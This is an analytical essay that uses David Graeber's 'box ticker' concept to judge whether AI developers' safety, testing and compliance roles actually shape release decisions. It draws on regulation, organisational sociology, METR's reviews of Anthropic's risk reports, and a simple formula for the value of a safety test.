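# Graeber's box tickers and AI safety roles that exist to show compliance

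## Graeber's box ticker and the safety jobs it might describe

The anthropologist David Graeber (2018) defines a box ticker in *Bullshit Jobs* as an employee whose job exists only or mainly so that an organisation can claim to be doing something it is not doing. His examples come from care homes, local councils and marketing departments, and none comes from an AI company.

AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced models, employ people to study whether those models are safe, test them for dangerous abilities, block misuse and write up the results. They also tell the public, governments and their own staff that this work goes on. A post or team with a safety title is a nominal safety role if its work has no effect on what the developer builds, releases or protects against. For example, a team might run tests and write warnings, and the company might then release exactly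 what it would have released anyway. Whether such roles exist, and how a job-seeker or an outsider could recognise one, depends on facts about particular companies. Graeber's category of the box ticker helps to sort those facts, though it fits AI safety imperfectly. Calling a role nominal is a judgement about its design and effects, and the person in it may be entirely sincere.

### What Graeber means by a pointless job

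Graeber first wrote about pointless jobs in a 2013 essay for the magazine *Strike!*. For the book, he drew on 124 accounts from online discussions of the essay and more than 250 testimonies that people sent him in 2016 after he asked for them on Twitter. He concedes that this material would not support most kinds of statistical analysis. His respondents were also self-selected, so their accounts show how a pointless job can work but give little idea of how common such jobs are.

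Graeber first defines a bullshit job as one so pointless or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify it, then asks why "Mafia hit man" seems a poor example. A hit man makes few false claims about his trade, so Graeber adds pretence to the definition. Nobody pays a hit man a regular wage for killing, so Graeber also limits the definition to paid employment. The final version covers paid work that is "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious" that the employee cannot justify it, even though the terms of the job oblige the employee to pretend otherwise. Graeber accepts that most jobs include some pointless tasks, but his book covers only those that fit the definition entirely or overwhelmingly, and leaves out jobs where the pointless share is anywhere near half.

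Besides box tickers he names four other types:

- Flunkies exist only or mainly to make someone else look or feel important.
- Goons do aggressive or manipulative work, such as lobbying or telemarketing, that employers need only because other employers have people doing it too.
- Duct tapers deal with a problem that exists only because of a fault in the organisation.
- Taskmasters supervise people who need no supervision, or invent pointless tasks for them.

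One job can belong to several types at once, and Graeber does not regard the list as complete.

### Five cases of box-ticking

Betsy coordinated leisure activities in a care home. Most of her job was interviewing residents about how they liked to spend their time and filling in a recreation form for each. The form went into a computer, where everyone forgot about it, and a paper copy went into a binder. Her boss cared more about the forms than anything else she did, and she got in trouble if she fell behind. Short-term residents often left the day after she finished their forms. She also played the piano before dinner while the residents sang. The forms were supposed to support this kind of entertainment, but in Graeber's telling it seemed like a reward for finishing the paperwork.

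Mark's case is closer to research. He was a senior quality and performance officer at a British local council, and one of his projects was to draw up service standards for housing. Residents filled in surveys and sat in focus groups, managers held long discussions, and Mark wrote a report. The managers praised it, mainly for its attractive layout, then filed it away, and nothing changed for the residents. Mark does not suggest that the report was wrong or badly researched.

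Hannibal, a consultant to the marketing departments of drug companies, charged one client about £12,000 for a two-page report to present at a global strategy meeting. The meeting ran out of time before anyone presented it, but the team that ordered it was still very happy with it.

Governments tick boxes on a larger scale. When officials are found to have taken bribes, or police to have shot citizens at traffic stops, the government sets up a fact-finding commission. Graeber argues that this implies that only a few culprits knew what was happening, and that somebody will act once the facts are in. He thinks the first is rarely true and the second usually false. He adds that companies do the same when child labourers are discovered in their garment factories. He doesn't count the inquiries that did lead to reform, so his example describes a familiar tactic but can't be used to judge any particular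 commission.

Layla's job is the hardest of the five to classify. She writes due-diligence reports for American companies. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a federal anti-bribery law, requires these companies to make sure they are not doing business with corrupt firms abroad. She spends one to two hours researching each report online, and an editor then puts her findings into a standard format. Sometimes she finds an obvious warning sign, such as a criminal case against a company's boss, but from her apartment in Brooklyn she cannot know whether someone in Guangzhou has accepted an envelope of cash. She puts the work at 20 per cent real and 80 per cent bullshit. Graeber calls the compliance industry an "intermediary form" of box-ticking and points out that government regulation explicitly created it. To show its size, he notes that in 2014 Citigroup expected to have 30,000 compliance employees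 by the following year, about 13 per cent of its staff.

Graeber was harsher in an interview with Suzi Weissman, which appeared in Bella Caledonia's *Welcome to the world of “flunkies, goons…”* (2018). There he dismissed bank compliance altogether, saying that staff approve every transaction and, because that would look suspicious, make up reasons to show that they looked into a few. Layla's account is better evidence because she does compliance work and allows that it sometimes catches something. The value of her 20 per cent depends on what her clients did when she sent them a warning sign, which she does not say.

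### The conditions, and how much each one counts

An employee is a box ticker under two conditions: the organisation makes a claim, and the employee's work does not make it true. The claim may be that the home attends to its residents' wishes, the council listens to its tenants, or the company checks its foreign partners. Disappointing results do not meet the second condition. A chemist who tests a drug and finds that it does nothing has still tested the drug. Betsy's work met the condition because nobody used her forms to plan an activity.

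Graeber's wider definition of a bullshit job includes pretence, which makes the category awkward to apply to AI safety. He treats the worker's own judgement as the best available guide to whether a job is pointless. On his terms, a safety tester who believes in her work does not have a bullshit job, even if no manager has ever opened one of her reports. The definition of a nominal safety role therefore leaves out belief, so an outsider can compare a claim with its results without knowing what the tester thinks.

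Box-ticking also tends to take time away from the purpose it is meant to serve. Betsy could not entertain anyone while she was filling in forms about entertainment. Graeber presents this as the most miserable part of such jobs, but he does not include it in his definition, and in Hannibal's case the main loss was the client's money. A safety team could lose time the same way if it spent weeks documenting tests instead of running more of them. But documentation can also get a result to someone with the power to act on it, so hours of paperwork are a reason to look more closely at a role, not proof that it is box-ticking.

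### When the work satisfies a regulator

Graeber limits the true box tickers to people who keep up the pretence inside the organisation, a qualification that matters a good deal for AI. People who are "just there to stave off the public", he writes, at least do something useful for the company. An IT worker gave him the example of projects to evaluate a computer system when managers elsewhere were making the decision regardless. The evaluation let the company claim that it had heard everyone and taken all concerns seriously. The staff soon noticed this and stopped taking the project seriously.

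A company may create a safety post because a regulator wants a risk assessment. If the assessment keeps a product on the market, the company benefits, and the post falls outside the core of Graeber's category no matter how little it does for anyone's safety. "Useful" in that remark means useful to the employer. Graeber does not apply this exemption consistently. He says that goons serve their employers well, but he still includes them because so many of them believe their work has no social value. In the interview with Weissman, his first example of a box ticker was a commission of inquiry, whose whole purpose is to hold off the public.

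The remark is easier to use if we separate what the company gains from whether its claim is true. A safety role can help win regulatory approval and still be nominal, because the developer would have built and released the same model without it. Another role, also created by law, can force a company to run a test it would have skipped and fix the problems the test finds. So knowing that a regulator required a role isn't enough to tell whether it has any effect.

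Graeber's critics raise a similar ambiguity. According to an essay on FocaalBlog, an anthropology site, a job that feels empty to its holder may still produce profit for someone else, as part of a system of risk assessment and insurance that the worker cannot see. On this view, Graeber's model confuses job satisfaction with economic significance. A review in the magazine Commonweal gives two explanations that a standard economist would prefer: burdensome regulation forces firms to hire compliance staff, or jobs that look useless have a use that their holders do not see. According to the review, Graeber dismisses both as unfalsifiable ideology, though he accepts that regulation plays some part. The dispute may well be impossible to settle for a whole economy, but it is easier to settle for a single safety job, because one can check whether a law or contract requires the work and ask who relies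 on it.

### The safety jobs at a developer

The job titles in this field are new. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), a study that drew on job postings and interviews, found only one posting for a "safety specialist", whose task was to test systems built on large language models for failures and errors. The researchers grouped it with other positions too rare for their own category. By 2026 developers had divided the work into several kinds of job, which two types of document connect.

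One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. A basic framework is a series of conditions. For instance, if tests show that a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, the developer must have certain protections in place before releasing it. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first published in September 2023. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of the company's own goals, rules for writing risk reports and having outsiders review them, and a section on governance. It separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic declines to follow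 on its own.

The other document is the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. It typically describes the tests that staff ran before release, the results, and the protections that the company added. Customers, researchers, journalists and officials can read it, but usually only after the developer has decided to release the model. The card can then inform them about that decision but comes too late to change it. The decision-makers may have seen the test results weeks earlier, or not at all.

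Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend, even in situations nobody foresaw. They produce training methods, experiments on problems such as deception, and written descriptions of how a model ought to behave, all intended for the people who train the next model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character and "constitution" of its model Claude. A constitution is a text that sets out the values and conduct the developer wants from the model. Such work can affect the product quickly if the training team uses the text. A research paper on a risk that may appear in some later model takes longer to have an effect, and its author may wait years to learn whether it mattered.

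Capability testers measure whether a model could do serious harm. They give it tasks that stand in for real harmful ones, such as troubleshooting a dangerous laboratory procedure or breaking into a test network, and compare its performance with the limits in the safety framework. Many also do red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking the model to test its protections. They produce findings, which are any results of safety work that could bear on a decision, such as a test score, a warning or an estimate of risk. These findings are meant for the executives who decide on release and the engineers who must know what to block. Because a test score has no effect until somebody acts on it, this job depends on a reader more visibly than any other safety job.

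Staff who work on misuse safeguards try to stop people from getting harmful help from a model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported in July that Anthropic was recruiting analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, with the aim that its AI should never help anyone build a weapon. The work also covers more ordinary content. In November Runway, which makes AI tools for creative professionals, advertised for a policy manager in *AI Safety & Responsibility Policy Manager* (2026). The job combines two quite different kinds of work. The manager writes content policies and turns them into instructions for the language model that moderates content, and those instructions take effect as soon as the system runs. The manager also turns audit and red-teaming results into ranked recommendations, which the product and engineering teams may or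 may not follow. Even if nobody read the recommendations, the instructions would still affect how content is moderated, so the job as a whole would not exist in name only.

Safety reporting means assembling other people's findings into system cards, risk reports and progress updates. Some of these documents have readers inside the company as well as outside. Anthropic publishes its roadmap with passages removed and gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects members of the board. One goal on the roadmap was to write a comprehensive internal report on how changes to the company's data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Staff sent the finished report to the leadership on March 29, 2026, and the company marked the goal as complete. The goal required only a report, not a change in data retention. Mark's council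 could have marked its housing project complete on the same terms. This similarity isn't evidence that Anthropic's leadership ignored the report, but it would take separate evidence to show that data retention changed.

Policy staff advise the company on law and deal with governments, so they mostly produce positions, briefings and drafts. Compliance staff turn obligations into internal rules and gather proof that people follow them. Anthropic's *Audit, Security GRC* (2026), a job posting from October, advertises a post on a security team for "governance, risk and compliance" that pays $255,000 to $270,000 a year. The holder works with outside audit firms to help run quarterly audits against standards for data security, health privacy and the management of AI systems. Of the jobs at a developer, this is the most like Layla's, with one difference on paper. Layla's part ends when she sends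 a report to a client, whereas the Anthropic team is supposed to turn obligations into controls "that teams act on" and to show the leadership how well the company meets them. Because the posting is the employer's own account of the role, it is decent evidence of how the company designed the job but poor evidence of what happens once somebody holds it.

### A new use for Graeber's category

Nobody appears to have applied the box ticker to AI safety staff before. Among the nearest attempts, *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia and Cerquitelli, 2026) uses Graeber's theory to study which tasks workers would want to hand to an AI agent. The study had 202 workers rate 171 workplace tasks and validated a five-item scale of how pointless a task seems. Rating tasks suits jobs like Runway's better than judging whole jobs, as Graeber does, but the study did not cover safety work. Orange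 Pill Wiki's *The Box-Ticker* links the category to AI regulation in general, but it is a weak source for its sweeping claim that every new capability creates new compliance requirements.

Research on an older kind of post comes closer in substance. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises interviews with 17 "ethics owners", people whose formal job was to deal with ethics at well-known technology companies or across the industry. They examined the social consequences of products and responded to outside pressure, within limits the company set, one of which was that ethics initiatives should not cut into profits. The summary also describes companies writing their own codes of ethics to drive off legislation, which is close to Graeber's "stave off the public". But people in these posts could still have changed products within those limits, and the interviews were not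 designed to test whether they did.

Calling a safety post box-ticking therefore extends Graeber's work to people he never studied. The people who wrote to him did so because they had already decided that their jobs were pointless. Many safety researchers joined a developer because they believe the work is among the most important anyone could do, but that belief doesn't make their findings any harder for the company to ignore.

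## Find the claim that the role lets the developer make

A box ticker needs a claim to support, so the first step in judging a safety role is to write down what the developer claims to be doing by having that role, preferably in the developer's own words. The record should also include who the claim is for and what they can check.

A company can truthfully say "We have a safety team" once it has hired two testers, and the claim is easy to check. "Our safety team tests every model before release" is harder to check, because outsiders see only the tests that the company publishes. "We don't release models that could help someone build a biological weapon" is even harder to check, and many people probably infer it when they hear that the company has a safety team.

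One role can support all of these claims at once. A tester who runs every promised test makes the second claim true even if no executive reads her scores. If the company uses her work to support the third claim but ignores what she finds, she starts to look like a box ticker. Whether the role is box ticking can therefore depend on the claim, and nobody can judge it if the developer speaks only of its "commitment to safety".

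### What the rules ask for

Developers make many of these claims to satisfy a law or keep a public promise. The most detailed current rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. California and New York have also passed laws. Companies made two sets of voluntary promises in 2024, one at a government summit in Seoul and one through China's AI Industry Alliance.

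| Rule or promise | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties behind it are binding | Final text since July 2025; the Act let the Commission start fining companies on August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Took effect January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
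| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary | Companies' safety frameworks fell due in February 2025 |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary | Seventeen companies signed in December 2024 |

Europe gives companies more time to bring older models into compliance. The deadline for models released before August 2, 2025 is August 2, 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

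The EU chapter comes closest to creating particular jobs. Signatories promise to define who is responsible for "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. A company can meet this duty by dividing the responsibility four ways. A board committee or an independent body oversees how the company manages risk. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and must not also run research or products. Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board that the process is adequate. Smaller companies have lighter versions of the same duties.

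A company could fill all four positions without any finding ever changing a model, even though the monitoring executive's job looks very different on paper from Betsy's work with recreation forms. The chapter also requires boards to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to these people, in amounts "appropriate" to the risk, but it gives no figures. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company with five testers and a company with two hundred could both argue that they comply.

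The voluntary promises are looser. In Seoul, companies agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to carry out their other commitments. The Chinese signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised to set up safety teams or similar structures, which a company can do by changing its organisation chart.

California's law, SB 53, mainly requires documents. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The framework has to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the law doesn't require a particular officer or team size. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It required developers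 to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, and it banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and centred the law on a published framework, bringing it close to California's.

That ban would have required a result, which is rare in this field. The EU chapter contains a weaker requirement. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must decide whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and if they are not, it must add protections and assess the model again. The Seoul companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. In both cases the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 instead regulates claims, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic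 risk or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds to believe them. California's attorney general can sue over a false statement, but a developer with a modest framework can comply honestly and do very little.

### Who gets to look

Even when a rule requires companies to disclose something of substance, they may have to show it to only one government office. Under the EU chapter, the Commission's AI Office receives a full report on each model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Companies have to publish a summary only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management and show them to the AI Office on request. This power is valuable for judging a role, since an official could use it to ask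 what happened after a tester reported a dangerous result, but job-seekers and journalists have no such right.

The power depends on having staff to use it. When the Commission published the chapter, the independent experts who chaired its drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They praised its existing staff but warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody free to scan the frontier of AI development.

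The chapter also lists signs of a healthy "risk culture", one of which is that staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports. This is the closest the commitment on responsibilities and resources comes to measuring whether anyone uses what safety staff produce, and the chapter gives it only as an example of an indicator.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects companies that sign to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. It also considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice and expects it to bring real improvement. But a company gets part of its benefit when it signs, before anyone in the new posts has tested anything, which makes Graeber's "intermediary" class of compliance work hard to judge from the outside.

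### How a duty produces an empty post

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for empty posts in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because the people around them expect it. A firm with the expected departments looks responsible, which helps it attract money, staff and official approval. When an expected structure gets in the way of the work, or two expectations conflict, the organisation keeps the structure for show and carries on the work separately. Managers avoid inspecting the results too closely, and everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are doing their jobs. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, a sick worker must see a doctor who follows accepted procedures, and it matters less whether the treatment works.

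This separation is called decoupling. Meyer and Rowan offered a theory and some illustrations, but no data of their own. Lauren Edelman made a related argument in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), using a survey of 346 American organisations to study how they responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The law banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. It also stressed procedure over outcomes and was weakly enforced. Edelman argued that these conditions led employers to set up equal-opportunity offices and write anti-discrimination rules partly because a court or an official could see them. In later work on federal court opinions, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, which meant that employers had helped to decide what counted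 as obeying the law.

The same loop could arise in AI regulation. The EU chapter's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If several large developers settle on a small team that writes long reports, this could become the standard that regulators apply to everyone. The chapter does have a defence against this. It often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, and its drafters wanted the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply.

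Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) reviewed later research in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* and described two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule and does not follow it. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test for biological risk and never run the test. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, but the work has little connection to the goal. Staff might run the biological test on schedule and record every score, although the test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling has become more common as outsiders demand more audits and measurements. An auditor with a checklist can fairly easily catch a test that nobody runs, but will pass a useless one, and its records may even improve the company's score.

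### Posts that gained influence

The same research also gives reasons not to write off a post because a company created it for appearances. Edelman recognised that some staff in an equal-opportunity office will take the law's aims seriously, press managers from the inside and give employees somewhere to complain. Frank Dobbin and John Sutton (1998), in *The Strength of a Weak State*, followed 279 American organisations as unclear employment laws led them to create offices for equal opportunity, workplace safety and benefits. Specialists in those offices gradually began to justify their work as good management and said less about the law. This helped the offices last but also changed their purpose. Similarly, a safety team that gains influence by promising more reliable products may end up with influence over little besides reliability.

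Privacy officers are a more encouraging case. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan (2011) interviewed leading American chief privacy officers for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*. A study from the early 1990s had found that companies neglected privacy until an outside threat forced them to act. Bamberger and Mulligan's interviewees said their companies consulted them on strategy and on the design of new products. Part of the reason was a growing profession, with its own association and shared ideas of good practice. Vague law also helped, because nobody could be sure what the Federal Trade Commission, the main privacy regulator, would object to next, and executives needed someone whose judgement they trusted. Vague law let the employers in Edelman's study comply through symbols, but it gave privacy officers authority, perhaps because they faced a regulator that might act at any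 time.

Bamberger and Mulligan chose prominent officers, who had good reason to describe their own jobs as influential, so the study shows that such a post can gain influence but not how often this happens. For AI safety, it suggests asking whether the people in a new role belong to a wider profession whose members would notice if they lowered their standards. It also means that a judgement about a role can become outdated. A team that was ornamental in its first year may be hard to ignore by its third, and an influential team can become ornamental when the regulator loses interest.

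### Checking a claim from outside

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the risks of its own models, shows how much an outsider can check and how much help the outsider needs to do it. Safety-reporting staff mainly produce documents like this one. One section covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

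The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses it if it observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public report placed the company below two, but readers could not check the figure because it rested on internal data and unreleased models.

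METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, could check the claim because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning.

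*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that a leading indicator in the private version implied research was moving 1.97 times as fast. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

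So the public sentence matched the company's central estimate but left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. In Anthropic's favour, it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, a reader couldn't tell whether "not yet" meant 1.2 or 1.97. This difference matters especially because the threshold also covers what the company expects, and a company that estimates 1.97 has good reason to expect that it will reach two.

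The private version is also evidence that the reporting work was not empty. Someone at Anthropic had worked out the estimate and written down the doubts, and the weakness was in what Anthropic made public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was disclosing alarming information that he thought it did not have to disclose.

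An outside review can also be thin, so it helps to find out what the reviewer saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the argument in the report's February edition for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR also doubted the staff survey behind part of that argument, since its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that METR's criticism caused the change.

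Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less to work with in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They reviewed another part of the August report for METR in October, using only Anthropic's internal version of it, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions and the conclusions stayed the same. A developer's announcement that METR has reviewed its risk report could refer to either kind of review.

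METR's access to more data led to heavier redaction. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to its November review, METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and which ones mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

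Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public analysis used a combined score from many benchmarks and found a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate for October can't show that a statement from August was wrong, but this one does show how uncertain a careful outsider remained, even with months of access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. The full case may be stronger, but readers have to take METR's word for it.

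Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Cotra noted that Anthropic had warned investors in a securities filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material, thought the company had already met it. On November 10 Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

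The redactions remain in dispute. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the redacted text, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that he recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets but saw no reason why it should prevent a confidential disclosure to Parliament. He asked for a copy by December 11.

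## Follow a safety finding to the decision it should inform

A developer can describe a finding fairly and still do nothing about it. Learning whether the developer did anything means following one finding from the person who produced it to the people who could have acted on it, then seeing what happened to the model.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a power company's network. Somebody has to ask early enough for the answer to matter. A tester runs the test and writes up the result, which has to reach someone who can delay the release, order more protection or change the training. That person has to make a decision and engineers have to carry it out, and the finding can get lost at any of these steps.

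| Step | Signs of a break |
|---|---|
| Someone asks a question | Nobody can say which answer would change the plan |
| Staff run the test | They start after the decision, test an older version of the model, or have too little time |
| Staff report the result | The summary leaves out the testers' doubts, or the result stays in the team's own files |
| Someone who can act reads it | Only other safety staff read it, or executives hear of it after the release |
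| That person decides | Nobody can name the decision, its date or the reasons for it |
| The model or plan changes | Executives accept a recommendation, but no new protection, restriction or delay follows |

A safety finding can inform a decision without changing the plan. If a test reveals no problem and executives release the model for that reason, they have used the finding. But this is hard to distinguish from a launch that would have gone ahead whatever the test showed. A rule written before the test helps a great deal, such as one requiring a model that scores above a certain level to wait for extra protections. Without such a rule, the best evidence is a past case in which a bad result caused a delay.

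One finding that has no effect doesn't make a role nominal, because the definition requires that none of the work has any effect. A job-seeker could ask an interviewer about the last finding that changed a release and the last serious one that didn't. If the interviewer can describe both in detail, the organization probably at least keeps track of what happens to its findings.

### What a test is worth if nobody acts on it

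A short formula shows how much depends on the later steps. The value of a test is

V = p × d × q × (H − C)

where

- p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw
- d is the chance that the test detects the flaw if it is there
- q is the chance that the developer acts on the result by delaying the release and fixing the flaw
- H is the harm that the fix avoids
- C is the cost of the delay, in the same units as H.

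Without the test, the developer releases the model and the expected harm is p × H. With the test, the probability that the flaw exists, the tester finds it and the developer acts is p × d × q. In that case the loss is C instead of H, which saves H − C.

Suppose the chance of a flaw is p = 0.1, the test always detects a flaw (d = 1), launching with the flaw causes a loss of H = 30, and delaying the launch causes a loss of C = 5. These numbers are invented. Without the test, the expected loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3. If the developer always acts on a bad result (q = 1), it delays the launch one time in ten, so the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the value of the test, V, is 2.5. If the developer has already fixed the launch date and won't move it, q and V are both zero, even though the test is perfect. In general, V is 2.5 × q, so a test that costs 1 to run is worth running only if q is greater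 than 0.4.

Because the terms multiply, improving one can't make up for a zero in another. A team that raises its detection rate from 50 to 100 per cent doubles the value of its test at a company that always acts on results, but adds nothing at a company that never does. In means–ends decoupling, where staff faithfully run a useless test, d is zero. A system card usually gives outsiders some idea of d because it describes the tests, but they have much less information about q.

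The formula assumes that the model launches unless somebody intervenes. If the developer instead held every model until it passed a test, a bad result would block the launch without an executive having to step in. The formula also assumes no false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged one safe model in ten, and the developer acted every time, the needless delays would subtract 0.9 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.45, from the test's value. The test would then be worth 2.05, and q would have to exceed about 0.49 to justify a cost of 1. After several false alarms, a manager also has a legitimate reason to be slow to act on the next one.

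H counts harm to everyone, but the developer pays most of C. If only 4 of the 30 units of harm would fall on the developer, acting on a true warning would cost it 5 to save 4. A developer that considered only its own losses would then ignore even a perfect test. Fines and lawsuits can change that calculation by shifting more of the harm onto the developer.

The formula covers one decision about one model. Alignment research often becomes useful only in a later model, so one has to follow its findings for longer.

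### Tests that reassure more than they inform

Safety engineers use the term "probative blindness", which Andrew Rae and colleagues wrote about in 2014. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) defines it as a property of an activity that gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems. The definition applies when somebody carries out a specific safety activity at a particular time, people intend or believe that it will provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs don't change as a result. The beliefs that count are those of the people who make decisions, who are often not the people who run the test.

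Rae and Alexander looked for such activities in official reports on four sets of accidents and found failures at different points on the path. The Boeing 787's battery maker scanned every battery for defects, but the scanner's settings were too coarse to show them. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a laboratory ran four tests on the cement for sealing the well. The first three showed that the mixture was unstable, but people blamed the tests, and the fourth finished only after the crew had used the cement.

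Other findings were weakened or left out as they passed up to decision-makers. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, engineers modelled the damage from a piece of foam that had hit the wing. The model predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers thought it was overestimating and judged, without much confidence, that the damage was acceptable. Much of their doubt had disappeared by the time the mission's managers used the analysis to confirm that the strike didn't matter. In an Australian home insulation programme, industry representatives warned officials about electrocution and poor training. Officials and consultants then held risk workshops and produced a risk register that left out training and workplace safety. Four people died on the programme's projects.

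The insulation case is directly relevant to safety reporting at AI developers because the officials already knew more than they recorded in the document. It also shows a gap in the formula. V is never negative when H is larger than C, but a reassuring report can be worse than no report if executives drop other precautions because of it. Rae and Alexander warn that skilled people can end up working enthusiastically on things that increase the risk of harm.

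Rae and Alexander separate probative blindness from cases they call "neither blind nor safe", in which an activity changes people's beliefs but no effective response follows, because the organisation can't or won't act. An executive who misunderstands a risk estimate needs a better report, but a better report won't help if the executive understands the risk and releases the model regardless. Rae and Alexander could tell these cases apart only by looking back after an accident, and they caution that their categories are no guide to spotting blindness as it happens. They also had to assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed, which makes wilful neglect hard to find.

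Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, draw a broader distinction. Safety work is any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as an audit, a training day or a risk assessment. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Because injury prevention is extremely hard to measure, evidence of safety work takes its place. They regard safety work as mainly a performance, but they don't conclude that organisations should stop doing it. Without it, an organisation couldn't persuade outsiders that it was doing enough, and so couldn't carry on its main business.

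This is a kinder account of what Graeber calls staving off the public. Counting a company's safety staff, tests and published pages shows only how much safety work it does. Following a finding to the decision it should inform comes closer to measuring safety, though the company can still respond with the wrong change.

*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks, and that line managers' aims took priority over their advice. The study was not about AI developers, but it suggests asking a tester which decision her current test is meant to inform.

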